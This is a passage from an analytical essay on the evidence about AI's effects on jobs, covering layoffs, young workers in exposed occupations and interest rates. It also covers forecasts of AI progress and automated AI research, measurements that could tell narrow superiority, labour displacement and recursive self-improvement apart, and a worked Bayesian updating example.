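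It also includes people whom AI didn't replace. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Others cut staff to pay for AI. Realtid's *Unga slås ut på arbetsmarknaden*, a Swedish account of reporting by The Atlantic, describes rumours that Meta planned more than 10,000 layoffs to help fund its data centres. A programmer laid off for that reason would have lost the job because of AI, although no AI system had taken over the work.

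Monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas show how unreliable employers' attribution of job cuts to AI is. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A change in AI systems' ability to do office work does not explain the thirtyfold drop between May and October. The swings probably depend on which large companies announced cuts each month and what reasons they chose to give.

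In summer 2026, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The same share of all American workers would be nearly 5 million people, more than twenty times Goldman's count. But this estimate rests on the answers of about 38 people, who may not know why their employers dismissed them. Three times as many workers said that AI had helped them get a promotion.

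Goldman estimates that employment in building trades connected to data centres is 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022, up from an estimate of 212,000 in June. The 208,000 layoffs should not be subtracted from this figure, because they are announced job cuts and the figure is an estimated departure from trend over a different period. But if most of the increase since June is real, builders and electricians have been gaining jobs at least as fast as Goldman thinks AI is removing them from offices. The national total would then hide the loss of office jobs, at least until the data centres were finished.

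### Young workers in exposed occupations

To isolate AI's effect, researchers need to compare people whose work AI can do with similar people whose work it can't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could do or already help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed occupations.

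That figure controls for events that affect a whole company. If a bank freezes all hiring, it will soon have fewer young analysts and young security guards, and the comparison excludes the part of the decline that both groups share.

The August 2026 revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), extends the data to June 2026, when the gap was 19%, up from 15% a year earlier on the same measure. For every 100 young people who worked in the most exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. For every 100 in less exposed occupations, there were 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Almost half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the comparison group. Even without any job losses from AI, the gap would have widened if young people had moved into building and care work for unrelated reasons.

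Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. A gap that is large for the people affected can have only a tiny effect on national figures. If 5 million young people now hold jobs exposed to AI, a 19% shortfall would mean about 1.2 million missing jobs, or 0.7% of total employment. Many of the people who would have held those jobs are probably working elsewhere.

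#### Interest rates and over-hiring

The main objection concerns timing. Iscenko and Millet (2026), in *The Trouble with Timing*, observe that almost half of the decline in the two occupations the study highlights, software engineering and customer service, had happened by June 2023. For ChatGPT to have caused this, companies would have had to try it, decide it could replace beginners and change their hiring plans within about six months. That is hard to believe, because firms usually reorganise slowly and AI agents still did badly on the Remote Labor Index more than two years later.

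Iscenko and Millet, economists at Google, blame interest rates instead. The Federal Reserve raised them by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, and the downturn in employment began months before ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Expensive borrowing makes companies postpone expansion, and hiring beginners is easy to postpone because they take time to become useful.

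Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. In their August revision, they find that the gap remains after allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and after excluding technology firms and computer occupations. They also argue that companies weren't just correcting pandemic over-hiring, because by November 2022 young people in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, and they have since fallen well below it.

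Both sides can be partly right. The early decline is poor evidence about AI, but the gap also grew by four percentage points between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked and while AI agents were improving quickly. Interest rates explain this later widening much less well.

The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that control for company-wide hiring pointed in the same direction but depended more on the choice of statistical method. The 19% is best treated as the size of the gap, and how much of it is due to AI is unknown.

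#### Studies that find little or nothing

Other economists have looked for the same effect in other data. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined the first summer in which they thought AI use might be widespread enough to matter. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis broke down the rise in youth unemployment by cause, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*. Realtid describes an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

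| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations, November 2022 to June 2026 | Employment gap of 19% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates against older graduates and young people without degrees, summer 2026 and earlier summers | No significant relative rise in unemployment |
| St. Louis Fed | Causes of higher unemployment at ages 18–24, April 2023 to late 2025 | 2.9 points from fewer openings, 1.1 from a shift to AI-related roles and specialised skills |
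| Tedeschi | Young people in more and less exposed occupations, since June 2023 | Unemployment rose most in less exposed jobs |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because three of the four studies measure unemployment, while the Stanford study measures employment in particular occupations. A graduate who trained as an accountant and now works in a café is not unemployed. Statistics also usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so someone who has never been hired by a software company doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. If AI mainly stops companies from hiring beginners, much of the harm won't show up in an occupation's unemployment rate.

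Fairlie and Wu partly address this problem by also counting people who want a job but have stopped looking. This raises the measured unemployment rate of recent graduates by nearly two percentage points, but there is still no significant increase in summer 2026. They did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and whether an occupation allows remote work. This could be because managers prefer to train beginners in person. It could also involve AI, since an AI agent can at least attempt work that a person can do entirely from home.

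The St. Louis Fed's split probably sets too low a limit on AI's role, because it treats the shortage of openings as separate from AI. A company that gives routine work to software might post fewer openings as a result. The study is better evidence that weak hiring hurts young people generally. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* reports that companies have been slow even to replace people who retire, and Tedeschi found unemployment rising among young construction workers and personal trainers, whom language models can't replace.

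Experienced workers may not be as safe as the Stanford results suggest. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025 and estimated which of them AI had probably displaced, according to UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs*. From 2025, these people took about a month longer than others to find work. The delay was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. The survey had no question about whether AI had caused the dismissal, so Goldman inferred it from the occupation's exposure, the industry's use of AI and whether the employer had abolished the position. The same method found no significant difference among people laid off before 2023, so the method isn't just identifying jobs in which searches always take longer.

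### Which jobs are affected

Job losses should cluster in work with checkable answers, such as programming, under narrow superiority, but spread to management, care and sales under broad displacement. The evidence so far doesn't fit either pattern neatly. IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026) reports Goldman's findings on where hiring has weakened. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza Artificiale, per i giovani il lavoro crolla del 19%* (2026) lists occupations that the Stanford study classifies by whether people use AI mainly to automate tasks or to help with them. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* gives industry figures for that month.

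| Kind of work | Easy to check automatically? | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Often | Weaker hiring; higher unemployment among young technology workers than among technology workers overall |
| Accounting and auditing | Partly | AI use mostly automates tasks |
| Call centres and reception | Partly | Weaker hiring in call centres; AI use in reception mostly automates tasks |
| Advertising, marketing and graphic design | Rarely | Weaker employment |
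| Nursing and other health care | Rarely | AI use in nursing mostly assists; health care added 17,000 jobs in November |
| Senior management | Rarely | AI use by chief executives mostly assists |
| Retail | Partly | Little change in November |

Software fits the prediction of narrow superiority, but graphic design doesn't, because no program can reliably score a poster. Call-centre work is also hard to score, since customers often disagree about whether their problem has been solved. There is no sign in management or care of the losses that broad displacement would bring. The evidence on sales is thin because retail employment figures include warehouse staff and managers as well as salespeople.

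A better predictor may be whether people have written down the knowledge a job requires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had declined among young workers in occupations that depend on *codified knowledge*, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, but had risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice. This resembles Reed's argument that AI systems lack data for most real work, and it could explain why beginners suffer most. A new accountant knows mainly what the textbook contains, while one with twenty years' experience has also learned which clients' records need closer checking.

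This explanation is hard to separate from the effects of education. According to TecnoAndroid, the study uses the formal education that an occupation requires as its indicator of codified knowledge. The gap between exposed and less exposed young workers also shrinks when the researchers account for education. Young workers in jobs that need a degree may have fared worse because language models were trained on textbooks, or because something else reduced demand for graduates at the same time.

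If written knowledge is what matters, a model trained on millions of advertisements can write an adequate one, which may be all an advertising agency needs from a new employee. The job losses would then be an early and limited form of labour displacement, rather than a result of superhuman skill at checkable tasks. How far they spread would depend on whether AI can acquire the unwritten knowledge of experienced workers.

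Industry totals can't clearly show whether AI is replacing clerical workers. Payroll statistics classify people by employer, so a hospital's billing clerks count as health-care workers, and hiring nurses could offset the loss of clerks in the total. Employment in financial activities has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. Insurers and banks automating paperwork could explain the decline, but so could high interest rates, which discourage people from taking out mortgages. The industry total doesn't show whether the lost jobs belonged to claims clerks or mortgage brokers.

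### Revenue, investment and adoption

According to UA.News, American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase worth 2.1% of GDP. The increase shows that investors expect AI to be valuable, but they would build the same data centres whether they expected it to replace workers or help them.

AI revenue also doesn't show whether AI is replacing workers or assisting them. Goldman estimates that the largest cloud companies need roughly $300 billion a year from AI to break even on their infrastructure, enough to pay 4.4 million people at average American earnings of about $68,000 a year. If customers bought AI instead of hiring, the effect on employment could be severe. But a law firm that buys AI for lawyers it keeps contributes just as much revenue as one that buys it to replace them.

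Surveys of firms give more direct evidence and mostly report small effects. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and others (2026), nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. An OECD survey, described in People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026), found that 11% of employers using AI had reduced their workforce in the previous year, and only a fraction of those gave AI as a major reason. More than three times as many had added staff. But growing companies may be quicker to adopt AI, so this doesn't prove that AI creates jobs. Where employers did report AI-related cuts, nearly half said younger workers had been affected more, which is consistent with the payroll data.

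Executives can also fail to notice jobs that were never advertised. If a claims manager uses software instead of hiring two assistants, the chief executive may never hear about it. And a three-year average gives a lot of weight to 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

Businesses still use AI far less than its abilities would allow. About 25% of American business establishments use it, according to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites, though the figure is above 60% in information technology and publishing. The survey counts an establishment that uses a chatbot to write one email the same as one that has automated its claims department. Today's employment figures are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs current AI could do if every firm used it well.

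The timing of automation also depends on the economy. Goldman's October 2026 analysis found that technology displaced more workers during past downturns, when companies facing weak demand tried harder to cut labour costs. An insurer with growing sales can keep its clerks and give them better software, but in a recession it may replace them with that software. Data from a year with 4% unemployment could therefore understate how many workers employers would replace in a recession with the AI they already have.

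## Forecasts, surveys and the measurements that would separate the outcomes

Employment data show how AI has already affected jobs, but people have to rely on forecasts for what it will do next. Many recent forecasts are about AI's effect on its own development.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

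Those two answers are compatible because the interviewers counted something as an intelligence explosion only if each AI system built a better successor faster than the last, until the process no longer needed people. Someone can expect AI to do most AI research and still think a shortage of computing power, which came up in 11 interviews, would prevent an explosion.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

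The interviews are more useful as a record of what would change people's minds. One company researcher was watching for a 40-hour time horizon, about five doublings away at four months each, which pointed to spring 2027. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, public models would get there around the end of January. A professor would have been impressed by 10,000 lines of correct code, and AI has since translated a 500,000-line program. But both milestones concern checkable work, so reaching them does not show whether other skills will follow. A start-up founder made the more informative suggestion of watching whether AI's abilities were becoming more even, reasoning that a model with serious weaknesses would get stuck on whichever part of research it did badly.

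### Two probabilities for faster AI progress

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, a threefold acceleration. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it rose a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require thousandfold growth each year.

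The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. The two groups seem to have disagreed mainly about whether AI would reach that level, and much less about what would follow if it did.

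These numbers are easy to misread because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027. Chan and colleagues' paper on intelligence explosions cites tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Someone who accepted that date could give the METR question a very low probability and still expect a huge acceleration in 2029. Even if the question resolved yes, that wouldn't establish that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because effective compute also grows when companies buy more chips.

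The groups disagreed much more about the rest of the world. METR asked about four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when participants were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were just 18 participants, but they fit the distinction between narrow and broad capability, since people can agree that AI research will speed up and disagree about whether anything else will.

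Clark's forecast of at least a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor by the end of 2028 sounds far bolder. He also gives a 30% chance for 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Together these imply at least about a 43% chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened by the end of 2027.

But Clark is forecasting whether a system will be able to build its successor, while METR asked about a rate of progress. Such a system might take as long to do this as people do now, so Clark's 60% and the experts' 20% are compatible. However, Clark co-founded a company trying to build such a system, and he relies mainly on benchmark trends.

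### How earlier forecasts turned out

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, against events.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
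| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
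| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers considered extreme, has been one of the most accurate forecasts. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it described.

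Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. The same progress that doubles a model's score from 2% to 4% later takes it from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

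Most of these misses follow from one mistake, expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did, so six wrong forecasts are much weaker evidence of a permanent bias than they appear. Some forecasters did well. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's one clear failure was also an underestimate, by 20 percentage points on a computer security test.

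Forecasters were also too sure of themselves. Carlini asked readers of his website for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. He found the same overconfidence on every question. The gap between 8% and 20% in METR's pilot therefore deserves less attention than the possibility that both groups are badly wrong.

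The record doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier. The largest errors in Todd's table concern mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. On GDP and employment, the cautious majority was right. The best-known failed forecast about jobs expected change too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. He was broadly right about the checkable task of interpreting images, but computers did not replace radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted images.

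### Observations that would tell the outcomes apart

An observation helps distinguish the outcomes only if it is more likely under some than under others. The table lists what to expect under each outcome, where "narrow superiority" means narrow superiority that lasts.

| Observation | Narrow superiority | Labour displacement | Recursive self-improvement | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
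| Skills transfer to domains left out of training | Little, or gains that soon stop | Helpful but not required | Helpful but not required | Strong transfer counts against narrow superiority |
| AI learns an unfamiliar job without a checker | It stays below skilled people | It becomes competent | No clear prediction | Success favours displacement |
| AI progress while computing power is fixed | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Continues, and speeds up if acceleration is self-sustaining | Whether progress depends on more chips |
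| Job losses across occupations | Concentrated in checkable work | Spread to most occupations | Few outside AI companies at first | A wide spread favours displacement |
| Labour's share of income | May fall, then settles well above zero | Falls towards zero | May fall as AI companies' profits grow | **Nothing for some years** |
| Higher scores in mathematics and programming | Expected | Expected | Expected | **Nothing** |
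| AI writes most of the code at AI companies | Expected | Expected | Expected | **Nothing** |
| More revenue and investment in AI | Expected | Expected | Expected | **Nothing** |

The last three rows cover much of the news about AI. They show that AI is improving and that people will pay for it, which was uncertain a few years ago. But another record programming score is not evidence for one outcome over another.

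Some of the other rows are informative in only one direction. Even if AI's skills transferred poorly between jobs, it could still displace most workers, because companies could train it on each job separately. The spread of job losses takes time to interpret, because even broad displacement might begin with programmers. The informative cases come later, when displaced programmers have moved into other work and we can see whether AI displaces them there too.

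### Testing transfer and learning on the job

A developer could test whether reinforcement learning in some fields improves a model's work in another, such as insurance claims, by starting with a model that has had no reinforcement learning on claims. The model would still have read about insurance in pretraining, so the test would measure only the effect of practice in other fields. One copy of the model would train on mathematics and code, a second would train on claims, and a third would get no further training. Experienced assessors would then grade each copy's work on new claims without knowing which copy had produced it.

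A useful test of assumption (f), that checkable gains spread, is the share of the gain from direct practice that a model gets from practising something else. In Yin and colleagues' experiment with a small model, direct practice on open-ended requests added 52.9 points and practice on mathematics added 37.7, or 71% as much. That share is high, but the runs were short. If it stayed near 71% in a leading model after far more training, the assumption would look safe. If it fell to 10% as direct practice pulled ahead, narrow superiority would look much more likely to last.

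One of Field and colleagues' interviewees wanted a version of this test for AI research. It would test research taste by having models judge which research ideas were good in an area whose papers they hadn't trained on.

Testing whether an AI can learn without a checker needs a longer trial. A retail chain could assign its shops at random to one of two AI managers that start as the same model, but only one of them could keep notes and update its parameters. Nobody would score their decisions, and they would see only what a human manager would see, such as sales, complaints and the annual accounts. Newly hired people would run a third group of shops for comparison.

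Suppose the yearly profits of similar shops typically differ from the average by 20%, and learning raises profit by 5%. By the usual statistical standards, the chain would need about 250 shops in each group to detect the difference, and it would have to wait at least a year. It could get results sooner by measuring something that shows up within days, such as how much milk goes sour. But the more the trial relies on such measures, the more the job resembles one with a checker.

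Beating the new recruits would be enough to suggest that AI could displace shop managers. But to support assumption (b), that training can take AI past human level on hard-to-check work, the learning version would have to beat the chain's best managers, preferably on decisions whose effects take months to appear. Tests in medicine and chemistry would take even longer. Another interviewee pointed out that proving a new drug works can take years of laboratory testing, and so expected AI's milestones in those fields to come later but mean more.

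### Measuring the loop inside AI companies

Outsiders can't run the tests that matter most for recursive self-improvement. Half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Researchers have therefore listed what they want companies to measure and publish.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, to find out how well one can replace the other. Suppose that doubling the researchers increased a team's progress by 15%, doubling the computing power increased it by 40%, and doubling both increased it by 100%. Extra researchers would then add little without extra computing power, and a million automated ones would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If doubling the researchers alone increased progress by 80%, a software-only intelligence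 explosion would be much more plausible.

The experiment would be expensive, so they offer two cheaper versions. A company could vary the number of AI agents instead of people, which would also come closer to measuring what automated researchers would add. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both. That would cost almost nothing, but staff estimates can far exceed the measured speed-up, as they did at Anthropic.

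A leading company could find out what happens when computing power stops growing by giving a research group a fixed staff and a fixed set of chips for two years. The group could use only models it had trained itself, because the company's newest model would bring in progress made with other chips. It would record how long it took to halve the cost of training a model of a given ability. Progress would be speeding up without outside help if successive halvings took 5, 4 and 3 months, and slowing because of diminishing returns if they took 5, 7 and 10.

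#### Spending by input

Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents. This division could change the answer to whether the loop can sustain itself. They found no public data on spending to run AI agents.

Their formula for the growth of research effort weights each input's growth by its share of spending. In an invented example, a company doubles its researchers, triples its computing power for experiments and runs a hundred times as many agents in one year.

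| | Agents take 1% of spending | Agents take 10% of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Share spent on staff | 33% | 30% |
| Share spent on experiments | 66% | 60% |
| Growth in research effort | 2.7 times | 3.8 times |
| Return to research if algorithmic efficiency triples | 1.10 | 0.83 |

Acceleration sustains itself only if three factors, including the return to research, multiply to more than 1. The return to research helps the product exceed 1 in the first column and works against it in the second. This difference comes only from a spending share that companies don't publish.

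#### Indicators of automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators, several of which companies could calculate from records they already keep. Four of the indicators relate directly to how much research AI is doing.

| Indicator | Sign that AI is taking over research | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power's share of research spending | It rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips or waste |
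| Computing power for internal AI use, compared with use by customers | It rises | Changes in the market or in what investors want |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Tighter funding or a change of strategy |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster | Better data or ideas from people |

None of these measurements is reliable alone. The number of researchers might rise at first, because people become more valuable when AI does everything except the few tasks that still need them. Falling costs can also hide a stall in capability. For example, the cost of scoring 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score any model can reach stays at 75%.

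Chan and colleagues warn that most of their indicators record automation only after it has happened. A worse problem is that one remaining human task, such as choosing the direction of research, could delay everything else. Automating that task might greatly speed up progress while barely changing the indicators, so the pace of progress and the share of work that AI does have to be measured separately.

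Companies may resist publishing such figures, since a breakdown of their computing power would reveal a lot about their plans to competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the figures in confidence and perhaps release industry-wide totals. In the meantime, outsiders can do a little with public data. METR, for example, has classified which improvements to the public NanoGPT training record came from people and which from AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues would like the same classification for technical advances inside the companies.

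### Updating on one result

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. It needs a question with exactly one right answer, but the three outcomes can happen together. So suppose the question is which outcome will have had the largest effect by 2035, and someone starts by giving each a one-in-three chance.

Suppose the retail trial takes place and the AI that can learn does as well as the new recruits. The second column of the table gives the chance of that result under each outcome. These numbers are purely illustrative.

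| Outcome with the largest effect | Chance that the AI succeeds | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow superiority | 15% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Labour displacement | 60% | 50% | 22% |
| Recursive self-improvement | 45% | 37.5% | 31% |

The third column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance of success, then divided by the sum of these products so that the column adds up to 100%. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out, and narrow superiority gets 15/120. The fourth column is calculated the same way from the chances of failure (85%, 40% and 55%).

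The chance of success under narrow superiority is 15% rather than zero because running a shop might be easier to check than it looks. The 60% is no higher because AI could displace people after ordinary training, without ever learning well on the job. Someone who raised the 15% to 30% would end up at 22% instead of 12.5%.

A new record in programming changes the probabilities of the three outcomes much less. If such a record has a 95% chance of occurring under narrow superiority, 90% under displacement and 98% under recursive self-improvement, the probabilities move from 33.3% each to 33.6%, 31.8% and 34.6%, respectively.

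Strong starting beliefs weaken the effect of the trial without removing it. Someone who began 80% sure of narrow superiority, with 10% on each of the other two outcomes, would still be 53% sure after the AI succeeded. A second success in a very different job, such as hospital administration, would leave the person who started with equal odds about 4% sure of narrow superiority. A second success with the same model in similar shops should change that person's estimate much less, because anything that made the first trial misleading could also have affected the second.

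If people choose the chances after seeing the result, almost any result will seem to support what they already believed. Forecasters who expect different outcomes should therefore publish their versions of the second column before the trial begins.
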